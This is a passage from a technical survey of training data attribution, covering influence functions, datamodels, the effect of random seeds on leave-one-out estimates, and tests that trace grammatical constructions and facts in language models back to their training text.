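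Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ)

where zⱼ is 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 if not. With 24 groups, a polynomial that includes every interaction of up to six groups has 190,051 coefficients. A sum of four products has 192 parameters, and it can still represent some interactions among six or more groups.

Heidari and colleagues compared these models on a task that requires chaining several relations, such as adding 4 and then adding 7. They divided the training data into 24 groups, with several groups teaching the same relation, and trained a separate transformer on each sampled subset. The first two columns give the normalised squared error on unseen subsets after fitting to 512 or 1,024 of these transformers. The last column gives the error in predicting the result of removing every group that teaches one required relation, after fitting to 1,024 transformers.

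| Datamodel | Error, 512 models | Error, 1,024 models | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Triples, ridge penalty | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Triples, few terms selected | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

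Doubling the number of trained models barely improves the linear datamodel, so most of its error comes from its linear form rather than from too little data. The tensor networks do much better, but Heidari and colleagues designed the task to contain the kind of redundant and complementary groups of examples that these networks represent compactly.

The advantage shrinks on more ordinary tasks. For the language model Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on subsets of facts about sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on held-out subsets, a single tensor network 67%, and the pairwise model 57%. On news classification, the linear and tensor-network models had similar errors in estimating each group's average contribution. One version of this error was 0.170 for the linear datamodel and 0.163 for the better tensor network.

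Good predictions on sampled subsets don't guarantee good predictions when a deliberately chosen group is removed. After 1,024 models, the datamodel with a few selected triples predicts unseen subsets far better than the linear one (0.271 against 0.669), yet its joint-removal error, in the last column of the table, is more than twice as large.

### Random subsets and chosen subsets

Random removals make the linear prediction look good for two reasons. The first is that the gradients in a random group mostly cancel, because the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss (apart from any penalty). If 1,000 removed examples each move a parameter by one unit in a random direction, the total movement is typically about 32 units. If they all move it in the same direction, the total is 1,000 units, and the measurement's second-order term, which grows with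 the square of the movement, is about 1,000 times larger.

The other reason is that a large random group is a fair sample of the data. In linear regression with few parameters, removing a random fifth of the examples removes about a fifth of the curvature in every direction, so the true parameter change is about 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the linear prediction, whichever fifth is removed. The linear datamodeling score does not depend on a factor shared by all groups. Random groups are the easier case, although the score can still fall as they grow, as MAGIC's does.

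A group chosen for its large predicted effect has neither advantage. Its members change the measurement in the same direction, and they are often similar to one another, so their cross-leverages are large and positive. If the derivative contains errors, selection also favours examples whose scores are mistakenly too high. Yet such groups are easy and tempting to choose. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that when scores are additive, finding the most influential group of M examples only requires taking the M highest scores.

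In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) used this shortcut to test whether dropping a small share of a study's observations could change its conclusion. Checking every small subset would take too much computation, so they used influence functions to find the subset with the largest predicted effect on the estimate. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could overturn the results of several influential economics papers.

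Refitting the model once without the chosen observations makes this use safer. If the conclusion changes, the study is sensitive to removing them, no matter how poor the prediction was. If the conclusion holds, removing some other small group might still overturn it.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2025), in *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping*, show that many approximations miss such groups, even in ordinary linear regression. We can see how by duplicating the distant point in the earlier example of fitting a line. The inputs are now 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, with labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0, and the fitted slope is −0.118. We want to find the two points whose removal raises the slope the most.

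| Pair removed | Linear prediction | Sum of exact single removals | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 and one point at x = 10 | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Both points at x = 10 | 0.037 | 0.071 | 1.118 |

The linear prediction selects the first pair. Refitting without that pair leaves the slope negative, so an analyst would conclude that the downward slope is robust. Removing both distant points changes the slope to exactly 1. Summing the exact effects of single removals selects the right pair, but the predicted change is so small that the analyst would still expect a negative slope.

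A better procedure is to remove the one point with the largest exact effect, refit, and repeat. It first removes one of the distant points, which raises the slope by only 0.036. In the refitted model, the remaining distant point has a leverage of 0.94 and an exact effect of 1.083, so the procedure removes it next. Huang and colleagues found that a simple recursive greedy algorithm passed their tests and could run orders of magnitude faster than the other algorithms that passed.

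Greedy removal isn't guaranteed to find the best set either. With ten copies of the distant point instead of two, removing x = 3 raises the slope more than 50 times as much as removing any one copy, so the procedure wrongly removes x = 3 first.

Choosing data to add raises the same problem, because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another. Heo and colleagues selected training subsets from a pool of 5,000 images of digits or clothing and trained small networks on them. The subsets with the highest summed influence gave a higher test loss than random ones. On the digits, the small high-influence subsets came from only a few of the ten classes. A greedy method that used the researchers' pairwise term to avoid similar examples kept the classes balanced and beat random selection at every subset size.

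They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples, selected separately for each of seven tasks. The average score was 63.0 with random selection, 57.3 when selecting for the highest summed influence, and 66.9 with the greedy method. On grade-school mathematics problems, summed influence scored 19.4 and random selection 46.8.

Linearisation error is only one cause of these failures. The scores estimate the effect of adding examples to an existing model's training set, but the final language model was trained from the pretrained checkpoint on only the selected examples. Summed influence and the greedy method share this mismatch and use the same gradients and inverse Hessian, so the gap of almost ten points between them comes from the greedy method accounting for interactions between examples.

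## Repeated training runs and the effect of random seeds

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models. The random seed sets the initial parameters, the order of the examples and, in networks with dropout, which units switch off at each step. Removing a large group of examples can change the output by more than the seed does, but removing one example rarely does. Training without example i can likewise produce a range of models, so there is no single model to check a leave-one-out prediction against.

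### Three meanings of "the effect of removing an example"

Write ξ for everything random in a training run, so that the model output function becomes f(w, ξ). A leave-one-out prediction can then have any of these targets:

- the *single-model counterfactual*, f(**1** − eᵢ, ξ) − f(**1**, ξ), for the ξ that produced the model at hand;
- the *average effect*, which is the mean of that difference over ξ;
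- the *change in distribution*, meaning any difference between the outputs that training can produce with the example and those it can produce without it.

Suppose half of all runs on the full data end with a test loss of 0.4 and the other half with 0.6. The table shows the test losses for the same seeds after removing one of three examples.

| Removed | Runs that gave 0.4 | Runs that gave 0.6 | Average effect | Distribution |
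|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.1 | Shifts up |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | Spreads out |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Unchanged |

Removing C changes every single run by 0.2, yet someone who trained a thousand new models without it would find nothing different about them.

### The part of the error that comes from the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the error of a prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part that it couldn't. Let f̂(w) be the prediction for some dataset and m the mean of f(w, ξ) over seeds. The error is (f̂ − m) + (m − f). When we square this and average over seeds, the cross term vanishes, because f̂ − m is the same for every seed and m − f averages to zero. What remains is

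E[(f̂(w) − f(w, ξ))²] = (f̂(w) − m)² + Var f(w, ξ)

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero for a method that predicts the mean exactly. The variance is the same for every method, and Ilyas and Engstrom regard it as impossible to attribute to data. Fixing the seed removes the variance and makes a perfect prediction possible.

When only one training example is removed, the variance across seeds can be nearly all of the error. Suppose that removing an example raises the mean test loss from 0.500 to 0.501, and that the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. A method that predicts 0.501 has a mean squared error of 0.000400, while a method that ignores the removal and predicts 0.500 has a mean squared error of 0.000401.

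### How many runs it takes to detect one removal

To measure that shift of 0.001, we could train R models with the example and R without it, all with different seeds, and compare the two averages. The standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/R). With one model on each side, it is 0.028, which is 28 times the effect. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 800 models on each side.

Even then, a difference of 0.001 would be only one standard error from zero. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.001, this requires about 6,300 models on each side, or 12,600 training runs for one example. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many runs.

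Sharing seeds can reduce this number a great deal. If each model without the example uses the same seed as a model with it, part of the randomness cancels in the difference. The saving depends on the correlation between the two losses in a pair:

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 630 |
| 0.99 | 63 |

Each pair uses a new seed, so the estimate is still of the average effect across seeds. In the LoRIF test, Li and colleagues paired their runs this way and averaged over 50 seeds. Pairing helps less when training is so sensitive that leaving out one example soon makes the two runs diverge from each other.

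Noise also limits how well predictions can correlate with retraining results. In the formula from Vary and colleagues, a perfect predictor has a correlation of 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variance to effect variance and R is the number of retrained models per example. Suppose the average effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.001. With a seed standard deviation of 0.02, λ is (0.02/0.001)², or 400. A perfect predictor would then have a correlation of only 0.05 with one retrained model per example and 0.75 with 500. Reaching 0.9 would take about 1,700 models per example.

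The numbers in this constructed example may be optimistic. The λ of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 is for random halves of the training data, whose effects are much larger than those of single images. If effects add up, the variance of the output across random halves is n/4 times its variance across single removals. With 50,000 images, that would put λ for single removals at around 43,000. Additivity is a crude assumption when extrapolating from half the dataset to one image, but λ would have to be a hundred times smaller than this estimate to match the example.

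Vary and colleagues can correct for noise using only two seeds per subset. They measure how much the output varies between seeds on the same subset, then subtract the corresponding share from the variance of the averages. This works well for large subsets, but with a λ of 400, the noise left after averaging two seeds has 200 times the variance of the signal. A 1% error in estimating that noise variance would be twice the signal variance.

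### Single-example effects in small image classifiers

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise directly. They treated the leave-one-out effect as a random variable and tested whether its mean differed from zero. To make exhaustive retraining feasible, they used tiny training sets of 150 MNIST images, covering three digits, and 500 CIFAR-10 images. They removed each training image in turn by setting its loss to zero and measured the change in loss on every test image, giving 135,000 training-test pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

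For each dataset, ten models were trained and the last five checkpoints of each were kept, so every comparison used 50 sets of parameters with the training image and 50 without. In some experiments the initialisation varied between the ten runs, while in others it stayed fixed and only the composition of the batches varied. A t-test then gave a p-value for each pair of images, where a low value indicates an effect that is large relative to the noise.

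| Network | Training data | What varied | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | 150 MNIST images | Batches | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 150 MNIST images | Initialisation | 0.331 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned with LoRA | 150 MNIST images | Batches | 0.786 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initialisation | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional | All 60,000 MNIST images | Initialisation | 0.761 |

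The last row covers a sample of 1,000 pairs. On the small MNIST set, nearly every training image had a detectable effect when the initialisation was fixed, but not when it varied. Fixing the initialisation helped less on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues report two different averages for the same CIFAR-10 setting, 0.487 and 0.623.

They also conclude that noise grows with model complexity. The transformer results support this, but the evidence from adding a third convolutional layer is unclear. They compare that network's average on MNIST, 0.370, with the 0.025 in the first row. But according to their full list of experiments, the three-layer runs varied the initialisation. If that list is correct, the average should be compared with 0.331, and the extra layer made little difference.

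The p-values are only a rough guide. If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, so averages of 0.7 or 0.8 suggest that the test overestimates the noise. The models with and without an image started from the same initialisations, which cancels part of the randomness, but the test calculates its variance by comparing every model with every other. The test also treats these 2,500 comparisons as independent, although they come from only 20 training runs, which leads it to underestimate the noise.

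Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs with low noise. Such pairs appeared in all the experiments with convolutional networks but were almost absent with the transformer. Selecting them by p-value is risky because a 5% threshold would admit about 6,750 of 135,000 pairs by chance alone.

Influence functions and gradient dot products may also predict poorly for reasons other than noise. Averaged over the same models, their scores did not correlate with the average effects of retraining. The correlation was higher among the low-noise pairs, but still weak. The scores agreed much better with the effect of one extra training step on the image, which suggests that they measure something other than the effect of retraining. The retraining averages came from only ten seeds and were still noisy, so these results don't show how well the methods predict the true means.

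### Predicting a whole distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the distribution of outcomes the thing to predict. They define the *distributional influence* of an example as a measure of difference between two distributions, the measurement over random runs with the example and the measurement over random runs without it. The choice of measure decides what counts as influential:

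- Mean influence is the difference in means, which is the average effect.
- Variance influence is the change in variance.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number, one can sort the outcomes on each side, match them in order, and take the root mean square of the gaps.

In the table of constructed losses, A and B have the same Wasserstein influence, 0.1. B has no mean influence, but removing it raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.04. C has no influence by any of the three measures.

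The linear prediction extends to this setting if we apply it once per run. We train several models on the full data with different seeds, differentiate through each run, and shift each model's output by the change predicted for that run. The shifted outputs approximate a sample of the outputs that training without the example would produce.

Different measures of influence can rank training data very differently. For a regression task on concrete strength and for MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of the training set, each missing 10% of the data, and trained 50 models on each subset. The top tenth of subsets by size of mean change overlapped with the top tenth by Wasserstein influence by 47% for concrete and 54% for MNIST. The overlap with the top tenth by variance influence was only 8% and 11%, about what would be expected by chance. Changes in variance were also harder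 to predict, and only exact differentiation through training predicted them well.

### Where the inverse-Hessian formula fits in

Differentiating through every run takes a lot of computation, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask when the inverse-Hessian formula gives the same answer. Let rₜ be the predicted change in the parameters at step t from removing example k. With learning rate η and batch size B, differentiating one step of stochastic gradient descent gives

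rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (η/B)(Hₜrₜ − ∇ℓₖ(θₜ))

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's summed loss, and the last term appears only if the batch contains example k. Suppose that the parameters have settled at a minimum. Averaged over random batches, r then changes by −(η/n)(Hr − ∇ℓₖ) at each step, with H now the Hessian of all the data. It stops changing when Hr = ∇ℓₖ, and if H is invertible this means r = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ, which is the influence formula.

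Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that r converges to this value without assuming that the loss is convex. Different runs can settle at different minima, and the formula then applies at each one. If the minimum has flat directions, r can keep a component along them that depends on the run's history and that the formula leaves out. The proof requires that

- the gradients and Hessians are bounded and change at a limited rate, and the parameters and r stay bounded;
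- the learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite;
- training converges to a local minimum and not to a saddle point, and nearby gradient-descent paths converge quickly enough;
- the removed example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, and every nonzero curvature stays above some positive level.

The result applies in the limit of long training and doesn't cover short runs such as the two-step example, where the formula and the exact derivative had opposite signs for A. In a test on the concrete data with a small network, the correlation between the two predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions hardly affected the measurement.

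A separate theorem replaces the training run with a probability distribution over final parameters, in which low-loss parameters are far more likely than others. In the limit where only global minima have any probability, the best small shift for turning the full-data distribution into the distribution with one example removed is to move each model's parameters by its influence function. This assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, so removing it never favours one minimum over another.

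Both theorems concern small changes in an example's weight, and removing the example entirely can have a very different effect. In the earlier two-parameter model, the formula predicts that removing B changes nothing, and the exact derivative also tends to zero. If B keeps any weight, however small, long enough training still fits both examples. Retraining from the origin reaches a different solution only when B's weight is exactly zero. Averaging over seeds doesn't correct a linearisation error of this kind.

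### Is leave-one-out prediction only noisy?

Earlier work, including the fragility study by Basu and co-authors, found almost no correlation between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond that "leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They trained 500 networks on the concrete data and, for each of four examples, another 500 without that example, choosing the seeds independently. Predictions from exact differentiation had a correlation near zero with individual retrained models. But when they compared averages over seeds, the correlation approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

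This shows how noise can hide a real relationship, but it is weak evidence that leave-one-out predictions are accurate. The experiment used one test input and only four removals, and with four points a correlation of 0.9 isn't significant at the 5% level. It also used exact derivatives, so it doesn't show whether the approximate methods in the earlier studies failed because of noise or because of inaccurate derivatives.

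### The case for fixing the seed, and the objection

Ilyas and Engstrom argue for the single-model counterfactual because people often ask about a particular model. Someone investigating why a released chatbot gave a harmful answer wants to know what shaped that chatbot, rather than other models the same code might have produced. Single-model predictions are also more informative in principle, because averaging perfect ones over many seeds predicts the average effect perfectly, but the effect on one run can't be recovered from the average.

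The objection to fixing the seed is that the measured effect may be due to that particular seed. In the constructed table, removing C raises the loss by 0.2 with one seed and lowers it by 0.2 with another. Each result is correct for its own run, but neither would help a developer decide whether to keep C in the data for the next model, which will have a new seed. The developer needs the average effect across seeds, and perhaps the change in spread.

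Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that even with all randomness fixed, a small change in the data can lead training to a different region of parameter space, where a prediction based on the original run is useless. MAGIC's accuracy with fixed seeds shows that this needn't happen when training is smooth.

"The same seed" is also ambiguous once an example is removed. One can leave a gap in its batch, as Li and colleagues did, or fill the gap by moving every later example forward. Filling it changes all later batches in that pass through the data and may produce a quite different model. Setting an example's data weight to zero leaves the gap, so the linear prediction applies to that version of the counterfactual.

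Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two targets by using each to choose training data to remove. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used EK-FAC influence scores to choose 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss. They tried choosing a separate set for each model from that model's own scores, and choosing one shared set from the average scores. They then retrained the models without the chosen images, using the original seeds. Both approaches improved test accuracy over training on all the data, and removing the shared set improved it more on average.

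If the scores predicted each run perfectly, a set of training examples chosen for that run should do at least as well as a shared set. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are better understood as predicting the distribution of outcomes across runs. But averaging ten sets of scores also cancels some of the error in each approximate derivative, which could produce the same result even if the effects on individual models were predictable. Repeating the experiment with exact metagradients would help separate the two explanations.

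## Language models trained with and without a known body of text

Researchers can retrain a small language model without a body of text, such as every sentence that contains a certain construction, and see which abilities it loses. A good attribution score should rank that text highly for those abilities. Sindlinger and colleagues applied this test to scores based on influence functions.

### Removing a construction or a fact

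They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical constructions, they trained a second model on the same text minus the sentences containing it. Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct one the higher log-probability:

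- *Quantifiers after "there"*: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- *Reflexives*: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- *Question-word order*: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- *Negative polarity items*, words that need a negation or a similar context: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

The facts were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right answer above every other candidate in three phrasings. The test included only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. Few facts in Common Corpus met this threshold, so Sindlinger and colleagues trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence mentioning both entities. They also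 removed sentences mentioning only one of them, unless that entity was very common.

The table gives the results for the largest models. "Lost" items are those that only the full model passes, and "gained" items are those that only the filtered model passes.

| Target | Items | Full model | Filtered model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
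| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Question-word order | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The two models in a pair start from the same parameters but see their data in different orders, and there is only one pair per setting. If the missing text made no difference, the change in order would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance can hardly explain 69 losses against one gain. For the facts, however, there are more than half as many gains as losses, so many of the losses may be unrelated to the missing text. Sindlinger and colleagues have another explanation for the gains, which is that removing sentences about Warsaw also weakens "Warsaw" as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. If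 that is right, the missing text may account for more of the losses than a comparison with the gains implies.

### How often the top-ranked sentences come from the removed text

The retrieval test uses only the lost items. For each one, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked about 5 million sampled training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten contained the target construction or fact.

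They compared three scoring methods that use the same compressed gradients but treat curvature differently. Gradient similarity ignores curvature. TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates curvature from products of the gradients of training and test sentences. K-FAC uses a Kronecker-factored approximation of curvature.

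| Share of the top ten, 5.6 billion tokens | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question-word order | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, but the share reached at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Both figures are still far better than random selection, since the removed sentences for *all* the learned facts made up only 0.6% of Common Corpus and 1.2% of Wikipedia.

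They also tested BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on question-word order, and did worse on everything else. The perfect score is almost automatic, because the researchers had selected the reflexive sentences by looking for words like "himself". "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ only in that word, so BM25 ranks sentences containing "himself" higher.

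Influence scores can also retrieve the removed text well when retraining shows no dependence on it. With 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, yet the influence scores retrieved reflexives better at small budgets than at large ones. For reflexives and question-word order, retrieval was only slightly better on items that depended on the removed text than on other items. A high score for these constructions may therefore reflect similar wording more than an effect on what the model learned.

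Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can teach a model to match "boy" with a masculine pronoun. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample for question-word order, only 62% of the sentences that the filter selected had the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it.

For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The test counts a sentence with one entity as a miss, even if the researchers had removed it from the second model's training data. The low retrieval figures for facts are therefore partly due to this strict definition of success.

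### Scores of unit length

All three methods use the unit-length gradients described earlier, so their scores give a ranking and not the size of a LOO effect. That ranking can also differ from the linear prediction's. To see why, write a = H^(−1/2)∇φ for the test gradient and bᵢ = H^(−1/2)∇ℓᵢ for the training gradient, both adjusted for curvature. The predicted LOO effect is the dot product a·bᵢ. The normalised score is

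a·bᵢ / (‖a‖‖bᵢ‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by ‖a‖ doesn't change the ranking for a given test item, because ‖a‖ is the same for every training example. But dividing by ‖bᵢ‖ can change it. Suppose that ‖a‖ is 1 and compare two training texts:

| Text | Gradient length | Cosine | Predicted LOO effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long page | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Short sentence | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

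The linear prediction ranks the page first, while the normalised score ranks the sentence first. The normalised scores also can't be summed to predict a group's effect.

Without normalisation, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, but normalising can favour short fragments. On Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

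### Searching pretraining data for facts

Chang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a 160-billion-token collection of web text, and scored all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts. To test the ten highest-scoring passages for each fact, they took one more training step on each passage separately and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did not retrain the model with any passages removed.

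| Ranking method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages that TrackStar ranks highly change the model more. Some of these passages influence the answer without stating the fact. For the question of whom Disneyland is named after, TrackStar's top passage is about a city named after Robert Gerlaw. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar ranked highest.

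The gain from normalising is surprising, because a passage with a large gradient should change the model more in a single step. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise from the scores. If so, the unnormalised scores were poor estimates of even the one-step effect.

As in the earlier tests, one extra step can have a different effect from retraining. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns very common facts early and that the gradients for those facts then shrink. A passage from which the model learned such a fact may therefore have a low score at the end of training.

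Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, divided each document's score by the length of its gradient, and looked for the answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents. They found the answer for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure. The sample also contained only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so it may not have included the document from which a model learned the answer.

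For arithmetic and algebra questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for only 7.4% of questions with the smaller model and for none with the larger one. The top documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, they included code that calculates a slope. This is a plausible account of how the models learned, but Ruis and colleagues didn't test it by retraining the models without those documents.

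### When the answer is discrete

A model's choice between two answers has no useful derivative. As the data weights change, the choice stays the same until the two probabilities cross, and then it switches at once. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it doesn't exist. Researchers therefore use a continuous measurement instead, such as the margin

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

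which is positive when the model prefers the right answer. Before normalisation, the difference in influence that Sindlinger and colleagues rank by is the predicted fall in this margin when a sentence is removed. After normalisation it isn't, because the two terms are divided by the lengths of different test gradients.

The choice of measurement affects the results here, as the choice between loss, logit and margin does for image classifiers. Summed log-probabilities favour shorter sentences, so Sindlinger and colleagues also tried dividing by the number of tokens. This cut the number of lost reflexive items from 354 to 222 and raised K-FAC's retrieval from 30.3% to 46.2%. For negative polarity items, it left 8 lost items and lowered retrieval from 50.9% to 27.5%. The order of the three methods didn't change.

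Even an accurate prediction of the margin can seem to contradict what happens to the answer. Suppose the margin is 0.8, and removing any one of 200 sentences is predicted to lower it by 0.005. Removing one leaves a margin of 0.795, so the answer doesn't change. Removing all 200 lowers the predicted margin by 1.0, to −0.2, and the model switches to the wrong answer. The answer depends on the 200 sentences together, although the LOO effect of each one on the answer is zero. This would happen even if the margin were exactly linear in the data weights, so it isn't linearisation error. (In a real model, interactions within the group could also make the fall larger or smaller than 1.0.)

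The same example shows why a retrieval score is a poor measure of the linear prediction's accuracy. Suppose that ten other sentences each lower the margin by 0.02 when removed. A method that predicts every effect perfectly ranks those ten first, so its top ten includes none of the 200. Removing only those ten leaves a margin of 0.6 and the same answer. A method that predicts the correct 0.02 for the ten but 0.05 for each of the 200 gets a perfect retrieval score, even though its predictions for the 200 are ten times too large.

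Retraining without the text can establish that a behaviour depends on the text as a whole, and the rankings can show whether high scores are concentrated there. But these results can't show whether the predicted effect of leaving out any single example is right, or whether an error comes from an inaccurate derivative, from curvature, or from the different order of the data. A more direct test would sum the unnormalised scores over the removed text and compare the total with the actual change in margin between the models trained with and without it. This would check the size of the predicted group effect, although a mismatch could still have any of those causes.

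In a different test, Ruis and colleagues used the scores to choose which examples to remove. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then fine-tuned it again without 2,000 of them. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 0.57 when they removed random examples, 0.43 when they removed those with the highest gradient dot products, and 0.38 when they removed those with the highest EK-FAC influence. The scores therefore identified groups of examples that affect discrete answers, even though Ruis and colleagues computed them from the loss. They warn that nobody knows in advance how many examples they would have to remove to change an answer, so a small drop in accuracy wouldn't have proved the scores wrong.
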